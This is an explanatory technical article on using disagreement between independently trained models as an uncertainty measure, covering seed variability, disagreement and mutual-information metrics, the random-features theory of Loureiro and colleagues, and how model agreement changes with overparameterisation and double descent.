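# Disagreement between independently trained models as a measure of uncertainty, and how it changes with overparameterisation

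## What it means for two trained models to disagree

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the function fits a set of examples. An image classifier, for instance, trains on labelled photographs. Given a new photograph, it outputs a probability for each class, and its prediction is the class with the highest probability. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same photographs produce two different models. Their overall accuracy is usually about the same, but on some photographs one model predicts "cat" and the other "dog".

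Researchers commonly take disagreement between trained models as a sign of uncertainty. They reason that if the training data determine the answer for an input, every training run should reach it. The model produced by one run is a *learner*. An *ensemble* is a set of separately trained learners whose outputs are compared or averaged, and each learner in it is a *member*. A deep ensemble is an ensemble of neural networks. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, writes that uncertainty estimates are used in active learning, to choose which new examples to label, in detecting anomalous inputs, and in safety-critical systems.

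Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2022), in *Fluctuations, Bias, Variance & Ensemble of Learners*, showed mathematically that two learners of a simple type become less likely to disagree as they gain parameters. If their errors do not become rarer as quickly, agreement between large models is weaker evidence of correctness than agreement between small ones.

### Why two runs end in different models

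The *seed*, the number that starts the random number generator, determines the random choices in a training run. It sets the initial weights (the parameter values before training), the order of the examples, and often how the software crops and flips each image.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, isolated these sources of chance. For each source, they trained a 14-layer image network 100 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, while holding the other sources fixed. The networks reached about 90% accuracy. Two networks that differed only in their initial weights predicted different classes on 10.7% of the test images. The figure was 10.6% for two that differed only in the order of the training examples, and 10.5% for two that differed only because of minute irregularities in the arithmetic of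 a graphics-card library.

To explain why different sources of randomness produce nearly equal variability, Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight by the smallest amount the number format allows, a difference in the tenth decimal place. After three passes through the data, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by more than ten percentage points. Both ended near 90%, but over many runs the one-bit change produced nearly as much variability as all the other sources combined. Training a network of several layers amplifies any initial difference, so the source of that difference hardly matters. They saw no such amplification in single-layer models, whose training always leads to the same minimum.

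Changing the random seed mostly changes which images a network gets wrong, and hardly changes how many. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, repeated the same CIFAR-10 training 60,000 times. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of only 0.15 points, and most of that variation came from the limited size of the test set. But one test image was classified correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. For the first image, exactly one of two randomly chosen runs is correct in 46% of cases (2 × 0.362 × 0.638). Someone who trains only one network has no hint that another run could classify these images differently.

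Models can also differ in their data or in their architecture, the layout of their layers. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports that changing the seed for the data split moved test scores more than changing the seed for training. But a new split also changes the test examples, so part of that movement may have nothing to do with the models. Shared training also affects how often models agree. Language models such as BERT go through a long general training and then a short one for a specific task. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports that pairs of these models gave the same answer more than 90% of the time on nearly all tasks. Agreement was only 1–2% lower for pairs whose general training had used different seeds than for pairs that shared it, but this gap was much wider on test sets that differed from the training data.

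### Measuring disagreement

The *disagreement rate* is the probability that two trained models predict different classes on a random test input. It is easy to interpret, but it ignores the probabilities the models assign to each class. *Ensemble variance* uses those probabilities and is the average squared distance between each model's output and the ensemble's mean output on a given input.

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing which ensemble member made a prediction helps in guessing the predicted class. It is calculated from entropy, −Σ p log p, which for two classes ranges from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (a fair coin). The mutual information is the entropy of the members' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions.

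Suppose five members judge two photographs, each of which shows either a cat or a dog.

| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' probabilities for "cat" | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.56, 0.57, 0.58, 0.59, 0.60 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Pairs of members that predict different classes | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.1536 | 0.0002 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 0.9815 bits | 0.9815 bits |
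| Average entropy of the members | 0.4690 bits | 0.9809 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.5125 bits | 0.0006 bits |

The averaged prediction is the same for both photographs, so a user who sees only the average cannot tell them apart, but all three measures give the two photographs different values. The measures can differ from each other in other cases. When only the predicted labels are compared, two members with outputs of 0.49 and 0.51 count as fully disagreeing although their outputs are nearly equal, while two with outputs of 0.55 and 0.95 count as agreeing.

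An ensemble of five models understates the scatter that a very large ensemble would show. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, correct for this by multiplying by N/(N−1), where N is the number of members. For photograph A, this raises 0.1536 to 0.192. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, found that when members are so confident that their average entropy is below log(2)/N, or 0.2 bits for five members, that entropy and the mutual information can no longer vary independently, which limits the values the mutual information can take.

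The *correlation between learners* is the cosine similarity of two learners' raw outputs over a whole test set. Raw outputs are the numbers a learner computes before it converts them into a class. In some models, this correlation determines the disagreement rate.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The standard interpretation of the table's last three rows divides uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the data and would remain even for a perfect model, as with a photograph so blurred that nobody could name the animal. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data or a better model could remove it. On this interpretation, the entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the members is the aleatoric part, and the mutual information is the epistemic part. Photograph A is then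 a case of epistemic uncertainty and photograph B a case of aleatoric uncertainty. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this decomposition as standard for active learning, for systems that may decline to answer, and for spotting inputs unlike the training data.

Variance splits in the same way. For photograph A, the total variance of 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.2436 is the sum of 0.09 within the members and 0.1536 between them. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses this variance split on the grounds that mutual information lacks some desirable properties, such as being highest under complete ignorance.

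Neither version's labels are guaranteed to be accurate. The five members may all be near 0.58 on photograph B because the picture is ambiguous, or because none of them has learned to use the shape of the ears, which would have settled the classification. The calculation gives the same result in both cases. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that the members' average entropy includes uncertainty caused by anything they have all failed to learn.

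*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) distinguishes approximation uncertainty, which concerns the distance between the trained model and the best model of its type, from model uncertainty, which concerns the distance between that best model and the best possible predictor. Models with the same architecture share the second distance, so their disagreement can reveal at most the first.

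A less compute-intensive alternative to an ensemble is the *confidence score*, the probability that a single model assigns to its own prediction. These scores are useful if the model has good *calibration*, meaning, for example, that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. But a well-calibrated model can still make uninformative predictions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a language model whose probabilities are perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, because it ignores the preceding text and always outputs the overall frequencies of words.

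### Deploying one member or the average

For squared loss, an exact identity connects the scatter of the members to their error. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it in a few lines. Take one input with true value y, let member i output fᵢ, and let f̄ be the average of the outputs. Each member's error splits at the average:

fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

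Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term, 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − y), vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The squared error of the ensemble's average prediction equals the mean squared error of its members minus the variance of their predictions, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. If photograph A shows a cat (y = 1), the members' mean squared error is 0.33 and the average's error is 0.1764. If it shows a dog (y = 0), they are 0.49 and 0.3364. The difference is 0.1536 in both cases because the formula for the variance does not contain y, so the variance can be computed without labels.

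The identity has different consequences for a user who deploys one member and a user who deploys the average. If the user picks one member at random, its expected error is the members' mean error. Scatter is one component of that error, so the error is at least as large as the scatter, and large disagreement guarantees large expected error. Averaging removes the scatter and leaves only the error the members have in common. The identity puts no bound on this remaining error, which may be zero even when the members disagree widely, or large even when they agree.

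The two uses can call for different training. In *Learning with ensembles*, Sollich and Krogh solved a simple linear case exactly and found that large ensembles do better when their members over-fit, following the noise in their own training data too closely. Such a member is a poor choice on its own, but averaging the members' predictions cancels much of its excess error.

Krogh and Vedelsby used the lower bound for active learning. They trained five networks on a simple square wave, and at each step they obtained the true value for whichever of 800 random inputs had the largest ambiguity. The ensemble generalised significantly better than one trained on random examples. They also noted that low ambiguity does not imply low error, because ambiguity only bounds the error from below.

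For any loss, *spread* is the members' average loss minus the loss of their pooled prediction. For squared loss, with an arithmetic mean as the pooled prediction, it equals the ensemble variance. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, point out that people often wrongly cite this identity as the reason why all ensembles work. They prove a counterpart for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, with a geometric mean of the members' probabilities as the pooled prediction.

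No such label-free term exists for the count of right and wrong answers, because the same disagreement can help or hurt the ensemble depending on the true label. For photograph A, 60% of the members answer "cat" and 40% answer "dog". If it shows a cat, 40% of the members are wrong but the majority vote is right, so the ensemble does better than its average member. If it shows a dog, 60% of the members are wrong and so is the vote, so the ensemble does worse.

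### Models with more parameters than the data require

A model is *overparameterised* if it has more parameters than it needs to fit every training example. The size at which an exact fit first becomes possible is the *interpolation threshold*. Researchers observe *double descent*, in which the error on new data falls as parameters increase, rises to a peak near the threshold, and then falls again. The second fall is surprising under classical statistics, because a model that fits every training example also fits the noise.

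Loureiro and colleagues studied this in the *random features model*, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so only the last layer is trained. They add a penalty on large weights, which gives the training problem a single best solution. The butterfly effect that Summers and Dinneen found in deeper networks therefore does not occur, and two learners trained on the same data differ only because of their random first layers. This setup is simple enough for exact formulas but still shows double descent.

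A single learner's test error has one part that remains after averaging over infinitely many ensemble members and another that averaging removes. For squared loss, the removable part is the Krogh–Vedelsby ambiguity, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/K in an ensemble of K members. The removable part causes the peak in test error at the interpolation threshold, while the remaining part changes smoothly there. As the number of random features grows without bound, the learners approach one common predictor, the *infinite-width limit*. At that limit, any two learners give the same output for every input, even when that output is wrong.

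### Agreement without accuracy

Real networks can agree closely while still predicting poorly. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models that were identical except for their random seeds and tracked how much their predicted word probabilities differed during training. The predictions converged sharply between roughly steps 16 and 256, when the models were outputting little more than overall word frequencies, the same uninformed prediction that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use as their example. The predictions then diverged until about step 2,000 as the models began to use context. Each model was improving during this divergence, so judging quality by agreement would have favoured the earlier, worse versions.

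The same thing can happen on a single input. Suppose all five members assign 0.98 to "cat" for a third photograph, which actually shows a dog. The disagreement rate, the ensemble variance and the mutual information are all zero, just as they would be if the photograph showed a cat, and averaging the predictions leaves the squared error at 0.96. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) accounts for this error with a bias term, the distance between the pooled prediction and the truth. The uncertainty terms can be computed from the models' outputs alone, but the bias term also requires the truth, which a user in deployment doesn't have. The user therefore can't tell from agreement alone whether the models are right or share a mistake.

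## How the correlation between two models sets how often they disagree

Loureiro and colleagues showed that for random features models, a simple type of learner, the disagreement rate depends only on the correlation between two learners' raw outputs. They also derived equations for that correlation. The same theory gives the error of one learner and of an ensemble of any size. Those errors also depend on how closely the learners follow the truth, which does not appear in the formula for disagreement.

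### The learners and their data

An input x is a list of d numbers, each drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A hidden rule, called the target, produces the correct labels by multiplying each number in x by a fixed weight, adding up the results and dividing the sum by √d. For a two-class problem, the label is +1 if this raw output is positive and −1 if it is negative.

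K learners train on the same n labelled examples. Each learner's random first layer turns an input x into p numbers and applies a non-linear function to each (an S-shaped curve in the simulations of Loureiro and colleagues). The results are the learner's p features, and training chooses one weight for each. The learner's raw output is the weighted sum of its features divided by √p, and its predicted class is the sign of that output.

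Training chooses the weights that minimise the average loss on the examples plus a ridge penalty, λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. The loss must be convex, meaning its graph curves upwards like a bowl and has no separate valleys. For classification, Loureiro and colleagues mostly use the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yz)), where y is the correct label and z the raw output. This loss is close to zero when z is large in magnitude and has the same sign as y.

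The formulas become exact as d, p and n grow to infinity with the ratios between them fixed. The number of features per example, p/n, therefore still distinguishes small models from large ones in this limit. In the infinite-width limit, by contrast, p/n grows to infinity.

### Four numbers that describe the outputs

Take a new input, and write ν for the target's raw output and μ1, …, μK for the learners' raw outputs. The simplified Theorem 1 of Loureiro and colleagues is that, over random inputs, these K + 1 numbers are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Variances and covariances completely determine such a distribution. (The covariance of two quantities with mean zero is the average of their product.) For two learners they are:

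| | Target | Learner 1 | Learner 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | ρ | m | m |
| Learner 1 | m | q0 | q1 |
| Learner 2 | m | q1 | q0 |

The variance of the target's output is ρ, which only sets a scale. The alignment m measures how much a learner's output rises and falls with the target's. The variance q0 is the typical squared size of a learner's output, and q1 is the overlap between the outputs of two learners. These four numbers are also enough to describe a larger ensemble, because the learners are statistically interchangeable, so every pair has the same overlap.

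In symbols, let g be any function of the label and the K outputs that does not grow or change too fast, and let Σ be the matrix in the table, extended to K learners. Then the theorem is

average of g(y, outputs of the trained learners) → average of g(sign(ν), μ1, …, μK), with (ν, μ1, …, μK) ~ N(0, Σ)

The left side is an average over new inputs for trained models, while the right side is an ordinary Gaussian calculation. Disagreement jumps from 0 to 1, so it is not a permitted g, but permitted functions can approximate it as closely as one likes because a Gaussian output is almost never exactly zero.

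Earlier work covered the case of a single learner, which requires only ρ, m and q0. Any question about two or more learners requires a new quantity, the overlap q1.

### From correlation to disagreement

Write c for q1/q0, the correlation between two learners. To derive the disagreement rate, draw two independent standard Gaussians, z1 and z2, and build the outputs from them:

μ1 = √q0 · z1

μ2 = √q0 · (c·z1 + √(1 − c²)·z2)

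Both outputs have variance q0, and their covariance is c·q0 = q1, as the theorem requires. Now treat (z1, z2) as a point in a plane. Learner 1 predicts +1 on one side of a straight line through the origin, and learner 2 predicts +1 on one side of another such line. The two lines cross at the angle whose cosine is c. The learners disagree when the point falls between the lines, in either of two opposite wedges, and each wedge takes up an angle of arccos(c) out of the full circle of 2π. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so

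disagreement rate = 2·arccos(c) / 2π = arccos(q1/q0) / π

*Self-Directed Linear Classification* (2023) uses the same symmetry to show that two linear classifiers at an angle θ disagree on a share θ/π of inputs spread evenly over a sphere. The mathematics is much older than machine learning. SAS's *Compute multivariate normal orthant probabilities* credits Sheppard (1898) with the formula for the probability that two correlated Gaussians are both negative, from which the disagreement rate follows by subtraction. Finch (2019), in *Number of Sign Changes*, cites Rice (1945) for the expected number of sign changes in a Gaussian time series, which is arccos(r)/π per step if neighbouring values have correlation r. Loureiro and colleagues added a way to compute the correlation for learners trained on the same data.

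| Correlation q1/q0 | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% |
| 0.9 | 14.4% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% |
| 0.999 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 0% |

A correlation of 0.9 sounds like near-identity, yet two such learners give different answers on one input in seven. The rate also falls slowly from there. For a small angle φ, cos φ is approximately 1 − φ²/2, so near full correlation

disagreement rate ≈ √(2(1 − c)) / π ≈ 0.45·√(1 − c)

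The disagreement rate shrinks as the square root of 1 − c, where c is the correlation between the two models. Raising c from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts 1 − c by a factor of 10, but cuts the disagreement rate by a factor of only about 3.2. To halve the disagreement rate, 1 − c has to fall to a quarter of its value.

The square root arises because a small difference between two outputs changes the predicted class only if the outputs are close to zero. The typical gap between the two outputs is proportional to √(1 − c), and under a Gaussian the share of inputs whose outputs lie within a small distance of zero is proportional to that distance. The average squared gap is 2(q0 − q1), which for a fixed q0 is proportional to 1 − c. As c approaches 1, the average squared gap therefore shrinks much faster than the share of inputs on which the two models predict different classes.

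The formula does not depend on the scale of the outputs. Multiplying every weight by ten makes both learners far more confident and raises q0 and q1 a hundredfold, but it does not change their ratio or any predicted class. The formula also does not contain m, so for a given correlation, the disagreement rate is the same however closely the learners follow the target.

### A shared part and a private part

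The covariances in Theorem 1 are those of a simple sum. If q1 is not negative, each learner's output behaves like

μk = s + ek

where s is a shared part with variance q1, and ek is a private part with variance q0 − q1. The private parts are independent of s and of each other. Two learners then have covariance q1, because s is all they have in common, and each has total variance q0.

Averaging infinitely many learners cancels their private parts and leaves s, so s is the output of an infinite ensemble. Each learner has covariance m with ν, so their average s does too. A learner's covariance with ν therefore comes entirely from s, and its private part is noise unrelated to the target.

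The variance of the private part does not depend on s, so the members scatter just as widely whether s is far from zero or close to it for an input. This limits how much the scatter can help rank inputs by difficulty.

### Two confidence scores for the same input

With the logistic loss, people often read a learner's raw output as a confidence score. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), converts the output μ into a probability for the class +1, so an output of 0 means 50% and an output of 2 means 88%. Loureiro and colleagues study how much this score varies between learners. Their Theorem 1 gives the joint density of two learners' scores, which describes how likely each pair of scores is.

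The derivation starts from the density of two correlated Gaussians, which MathWorld's *Bivariate Normal Distribution* gives in its general form. Here both variances are q0 and the correlation is q1/q0. A score a corresponds to the raw output L(a) = ln(a/(1 − a)), and converting outputs into scores divides the density by a(1 − a) for each learner. For scores a and b, the result is

density(a, b) = exp(−[q0·L(a)² − 2·q1·L(a)·L(b) + q0·L(b)²] / [2(q0² − q1²)]) / [2π·√(q0² − q1²) · a(1 − a) · b(1 − b)]

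For example, let q0 = 4 and the correlation be 0.9, so that q1 = 3.6 and the private variance is 0.4. Suppose learner 1 has a raw output of 2 on a photograph, so it is 88% confident. What would learner 2 output on the same photograph?

Given learner 1's output of 2, the best estimate of the shared part is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The estimate is below 2 because learner 1's private part was probably positive and raised its output. The shared part has variance q1 − q1²/q0 = 0.36 around this estimate, and learner 2's own private part adds variance 0.4. Learner 2's output is therefore Gaussian with mean 1.8, variance 0.76 and standard deviation 0.87. It disagrees with learner 1 if its output is negative, which means more than 2.06 standard deviations below the mean. This happens about 2% of the time.

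The predicted class is therefore quite stable, but learner 2's raw output varies widely. In 95% of cases it lies between 0.09 and 3.51, which corresponds to a confidence between 52% and 97%.

At lower confidence, the predicted class also often differs between learners. If learner 1's output is 0.5 (62% confidence), learner 2's output has a mean of 0.45 and the same standard deviation as before, so learner 2 predicts the other class about 30% of the time. The overall disagreement rate of 14.4% is an average over all inputs, and those near the boundary contribute most of it.

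### The error of one learner and of an ensemble

A learner is wrong when its output and the target's have different signs, so its error is a disagreement rate too, this time between learner and target. The same wedge argument applies with the correlation m/√(ρ·q0):

error of one learner = arccos(m / √(ρ·q0)) / π

In an ensemble that averages the outputs of K learners, the average has variance q1 + (q0 − q1)/K, because averaging divides the private variance by K. Its covariance with the target is still m, so

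error of K averaged learners = arccos(m / √(ρ·(q1 + (q0 − q1)/K))) / π

error of an infinite ensemble = arccos(m / √(ρ·q1)) / π

For the last of these, Loureiro and colleagues replace q0 with q1 in the single-learner formula. Their formula for K learners agrees with averages over 1,000 simulated experiments.

Mean squared error in regression follows the same pattern. When the value to predict is the target's output, the average of K learners has error ρ + q1 − 2m + (q0 − q1)/K. A single learner therefore has error ρ + q0 − 2m, and an infinite ensemble has error ρ + q1 − 2m. The difference, q0 − q1, is both the private variance and the Krogh–Vedelsby ambiguity.

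To see how loosely disagreement constrains error, keep q0 = 4 and q1 = 3.6, set ρ = 1 and vary only the alignment. The disagreement rate is 14.4% in every row of this table:

| Alignment m | Error of one learner | Error of three averaged | Error of an infinite ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.897 (the maximum) | 10.2% | 6.1% | 0% |
| 1.782 | 15.0% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 32.7% | 32.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

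These values illustrate the formulas, and training on a particular dataset would produce only some of the combinations. The alignment cannot exceed √(ρ·q1), because the shared part would then have a correlation above 1 with the target. The disagreement rate therefore implies a minimum error for a single learner. If two interchangeable learners disagree on 14.4% of inputs, each must be wrong on at least 10.2%. It implies no useful maximum, because learners with zero alignment do no better than chance. The disagreement rate also does not determine how much averaging helps. An infinite ensemble removes all the error in the top row, 3.8 percentage points in the second and one point in the third.

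The same gap appears on individual inputs. On the earlier photograph, learner 1 is 88% confident and learner 2 would differ from it 2% of the time. Given learner 1's output of 2, the target's output is Gaussian with mean 2m/q0 and variance ρ − m²/q0. Learner 1 is therefore right on 97.5% of such inputs when m = 1.782, so its 88% confidence is too low, but on only 72% when m = 1, so its confidence is too high. Learner 2 would differ 2% of the time in both cases.

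### Averaging scores or counting votes

Two common ways to combine the members of an ensemble are score averaging and majority vote. Score averaging adds up the raw outputs and takes the sign of the sum. Majority vote converts each output into a class first and takes the class with the most votes. The two methods can give different answers. If three members output 3, −0.5 and −0.5, the sum is 2, so score averaging gives +1, but majority vote gives −1 because two of the three outputs are negative.

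Loureiro and colleagues compared the two methods for K = 3 over a range of model sizes, using logistic loss and almost no ridge penalty (λ = 0.0001). Averaging had the lower error at every size. They suggest, as an intuition, that with so little penalty each learner separates the training examples by the widest possible margin, and averaging combines these margins over several draws of the random features.

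Theorem 1 also implies a more general reason. Given the outputs of all K learners, the expected value of the target's output is

m·(μ1 + … + μK) / (q0 + (K − 1)·q1)

If m is positive, the more probable label is therefore always the sign of the sum. No other way of combining the raw outputs can have a lower error in this setting, so voting can at best match averaging. In the top row of the table above, averaging three learners gives an error of 6.1%, while a three-way vote gives about 7.0% by numerical integration. Voting loses information because a learner with an output of 0.1 counts as much as one with an output of 5.

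The advantage disappears in very large ensembles. For a given shared part s, each learner votes for the sign of s more than half the time, because its private part is as likely to be positive as negative. With infinitely many learners, the majority always matches the sign of s, which is also the sign of the average.

Loureiro and colleagues found no closed formula for the error of the vote. With three learners, this error depends on the signs of four correlated Gaussians, one for each learner and one for the target. Abrahamson (1964) notes in *Orthant Probabilities for the Quadrivariate Normal Distribution* that the probability of four such variables all being positive has no closed expression in general.

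### How training determines the overlap

All of this requires values for m, q0 and q1, which depend on the number of examples, the number of features, the loss and the ridge penalty. Loureiro and colleagues obtain them from a set of fixed-point equations, which give each unknown as a function of the others. A solution is a set of values that the equations return unchanged, and one can look for it by starting from a guess and applying the equations repeatedly.

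The equations alternate between the examples and the weights. On the side of the examples, consider one training example and the output ω that a learner would have had on it if it had not trained on it. Including the example moves the output towards its label, to the value x that minimises

(x − ω)²/(2v) + loss(y, x)

The number v, which the equations also determine, sets how easily the output moves. The distance moved, divided by v, is the example's pull on the learner. For the logistic loss, the pull has the sign of the label and its size is 1 minus the learner's fitted confidence in the correct class, so an example has almost no pull when the learner is nearly certain of the correct class.

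The equations for the weights add up the pulls of all the examples and convert them into new values of m and q0, in a way that depends on the ridge penalty and the statistics of the random features. The equations for m, q0 and v do not contain q1, so one can solve them first, exactly as for a single learner.

The overlap comes last. Two learners see the same examples with the same labels, so their pulls are related. Let r be the average product of the two learners' pulls on an example, multiplied by n/p, and let t measure how strongly the pulls drive a learner towards the target. Because the two random first layers are independent, the equation takes a short form, which the derivation gives for a target with ρ = 1:

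q1 = m² · (1 + r/t²) = m² + m²·r/t²

The first term, m², is the overlap that two learners have only because both resemble the target. The second term comes from fitting the same examples. With the logistic loss, both pulls on an example have the sign of its label, so their product is positive and the shared examples always add to the overlap. The average r depends on q1, because learners with similar outputs do poorly on the same examples, so this is also a fixed-point equation with one unknown.

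For squared loss the circle is easy to close. Substituting the expressions that Loureiro and colleagues give for r and t yields

q1 = m² · (1 + (d/n)·(1 + q1 − 2m))

The bracket 1 + q1 − 2m is the error of an infinite ensemble when ρ = 1, so the learners' overlap q1 exceeds m² in proportion to the error they share. With twice as many examples as input dimensions (d/n = 0.5) and m = 0.8, q1 is 0.659. Of this, 0.64 (m²) comes from the learners' resemblance to the target and 0.019 from the shared examples. The infinite ensemble has an error of 0.059.

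Disagreement depends on both the overlap and q0, through their ratio. In this theory, the ratio rises with p/n as models gain features, so larger models agree more.

### Assumptions behind the formulas

The arccos formula requires jointly Gaussian outputs, and here they are Gaussian because the inputs are Gaussian and the dimensions are very large. The outputs of real classifiers may not be. In the extreme case, two learners always output +1 or −1, each equally often, and their disagreement rate is (1 − c)/2. A correlation of 0.9 then gives 5% disagreement, compared with 14.4% under the Gaussian formula, and 0.99 gives 0.5%, compared with 4.5%. The square-root law no longer holds because no outputs lie near zero. A network that is confident on almost every input may be closer to this case than to the Gaussian one, so using the arccos formula to convert its measured correlation into a disagreement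 rate could be badly wrong. The formula also applies only to two classes.

The convex loss and the fixed first layer exclude most of what makes two runs of a deep network differ, including the order of the examples and the different features each run learns. Loureiro and colleagues prove a more general result, Theorem 2, which allows other kinds of features, noisy labels and learners that train jointly. It replaces the single overlap q1 with a separate overlap for each pair of learners, but the features are still fixed.

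New inputs must come from the same distribution as the training examples, because the four numbers are averages over that distribution and can all change if the inputs change. Disagreement measured on familiar inputs therefore gives no guarantee about unfamiliar ones, which are often the ones people want an uncertainty estimate for.

The proof has some gaps. It treats the features as Gaussian, relying on other work that uses partly proofs and partly numerical evidence to show that random features behave like Gaussian ones. It also assumes that the fixed-point equations have only one solution when the ridge penalty vanishes. Loureiro and colleagues had shown this for similar equations for a single learner. In the 2022 paper, they expected it to hold for ensembles too but left the proof for a longer version.

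## What happens to the correlation as models get more parameters

As random features models trained with squared loss grow, the correlation between two learners drops sharply at the interpolation threshold, then recovers and approaches 1. The learners' error levels off above zero because part of it comes from the training data they share.

### Squared loss

Loureiro and colleagues tracked q0, the variance of one learner's output, and q1, the overlap between two learners, as the number of features per training example (p/n) increased. They used twice as many examples as input dimensions (n/d = 2) and a ridge penalty of 0.000001, and trained the learners to predict the target's raw output rather than its sign. As the penalty shrinks to zero, q0 diverges at p = n while q1 stays finite. The correlation q1/q0 therefore drops to zero at that point, so two learners trained on the same examples give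 uncorrelated outputs for new inputs.

At p = n a learner has one weight per example, so in general only one set of weights fits every example. Each feature also has a non-linear component, which is useless for predicting a linear target and acts like noise. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues, 2020) attributes the peak to the learner fitting this noise, along with any noise in the labels. Fitting the noise can take enormous weights, and the non-linear component depends on the random first layer, so each learner makes different errors. If p is larger than n, many sets of weights fit the examples and training picks the smallest. The noise then spreads over more features and largely averages out.

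Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, derived a formula for the average squared gap between two learners' outputs, which equals 2(q0 − q1). It closely matched their simulations with 512 input dimensions and 1,024 examples. With no ridge penalty, p > n and a target of variance 1, it reduces to

q0 − q1 = (1 − m + σ²) / (p/n − 1)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the training labels, which is zero in the curves of Loureiro and colleagues. The alignment m between learner and target solves

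(d/n)·m·(1 − m + ω) = 1 − m

where ω is the variance of a feature's non-linear component divided by that of its linear component. It is about 0.095 for the S-shaped function that Loureiro and colleagues use. This equation does not contain p, and neither does the equation that gives q1 from m. Once p passes n, m and q1 therefore stop changing, and any further rise in the correlation comes from a fall in q0.

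The values in the table are calculated from these formulas at n/d = 2, with no label noise and zero penalty, not read from the published curves. The first two rows use the longer formula that Lee and colleagues give for p < n.

| Features per example (p/n) | q1 | q0 | Correlation | Squared error of one learner | Squared error of an infinite ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.568 | 1.000 | 0.57 | 0.528 | 0.096 |
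| 0.9 | 0.824 | 1.764 | 0.47 | 0.955 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.850 | infinite | 0 | infinite | 0.011 |
| 1.1 | 0.850 | 1.655 | 0.51 | 0.816 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.91 | 0.092 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.850 | 0.859 | 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| No limit | 0.850 | 0.850 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

Adding parameters can reduce agreement between models. Between p/n = 0.5 and p/n = 1, the correlation falls from 0.57 to zero while a single learner's error grows, so disagreement is a useful warning in this range. Loureiro and colleagues also report a smaller bump in q0 − q1 where the number of features equals the number of input dimensions, which here is at p/n = 0.5.

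Beyond the threshold, disagreement and error fall together at first. At p/n = 2, almost nine tenths of a single learner's error (0.081 of 0.092) is private, meaning that averaging over learners would remove it. At p/n = 10, less than half is private, and this share continues to shrink towards zero as p/n grows.

### Logistic loss

A classifier fits the training data when it gets the sign of each output right, which is easier than matching a number exactly. The interpolation threshold is therefore the model size at which some set of weights first separates the two classes in the training data, and it lies below p = n. With uniformly random labels, separation becomes possible at p/n = 0.5. Labels that follow a rule are easier to separate, and for the settings of Loureiro and colleagues, the standard separability calculation for Gaussian features gives a threshold of about p/n = 0.35.

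Below this point, a finite set of weights minimises the logistic loss even without a penalty. Above it, scaling up weights that separate the training classes always lowers the loss, so only the ridge penalty keeps the weights finite.

With n/d = 2 and a penalty of 0.0001, Loureiro and colleagues found a kink at the threshold in the curves for m, q0, q1 and the ratio q1/q0. The part of the error that averaging removes has a kink there too. The disagreement rate falls as p/n grows, both in theory and in their simulations. Averaging learners helps most in small models, where the learners disagree most. Past the threshold, the error of an infinite ensemble stays constant, as it does with squared loss.

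### Why infinitely wide learners agree

With squared loss, a learner's prediction depends on its features only through a measure of similarity between inputs. The similarity of two inputs is the product of a feature's values on them, averaged over all p features. The function that gives the similarity of any two inputs is called a *kernel*.

At finite p, the kernel is an average over p random features, so it differs from seed to seed. As p grows, it converges to a fixed function by the law of large numbers. In the limit, every learner uses the same kernel and the same training examples, so they all produce the same output. Then q1 equals q0, the correlation is 1 and the disagreement rate is zero. The argument also covers logistic loss with a ridge penalty, because that solution also depends on the features only through the kernel.

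The common prediction still has an error (0.011 in the table), because even an infinitely wide learner has only a finite number of examples, and these don't determine the target's values between them.

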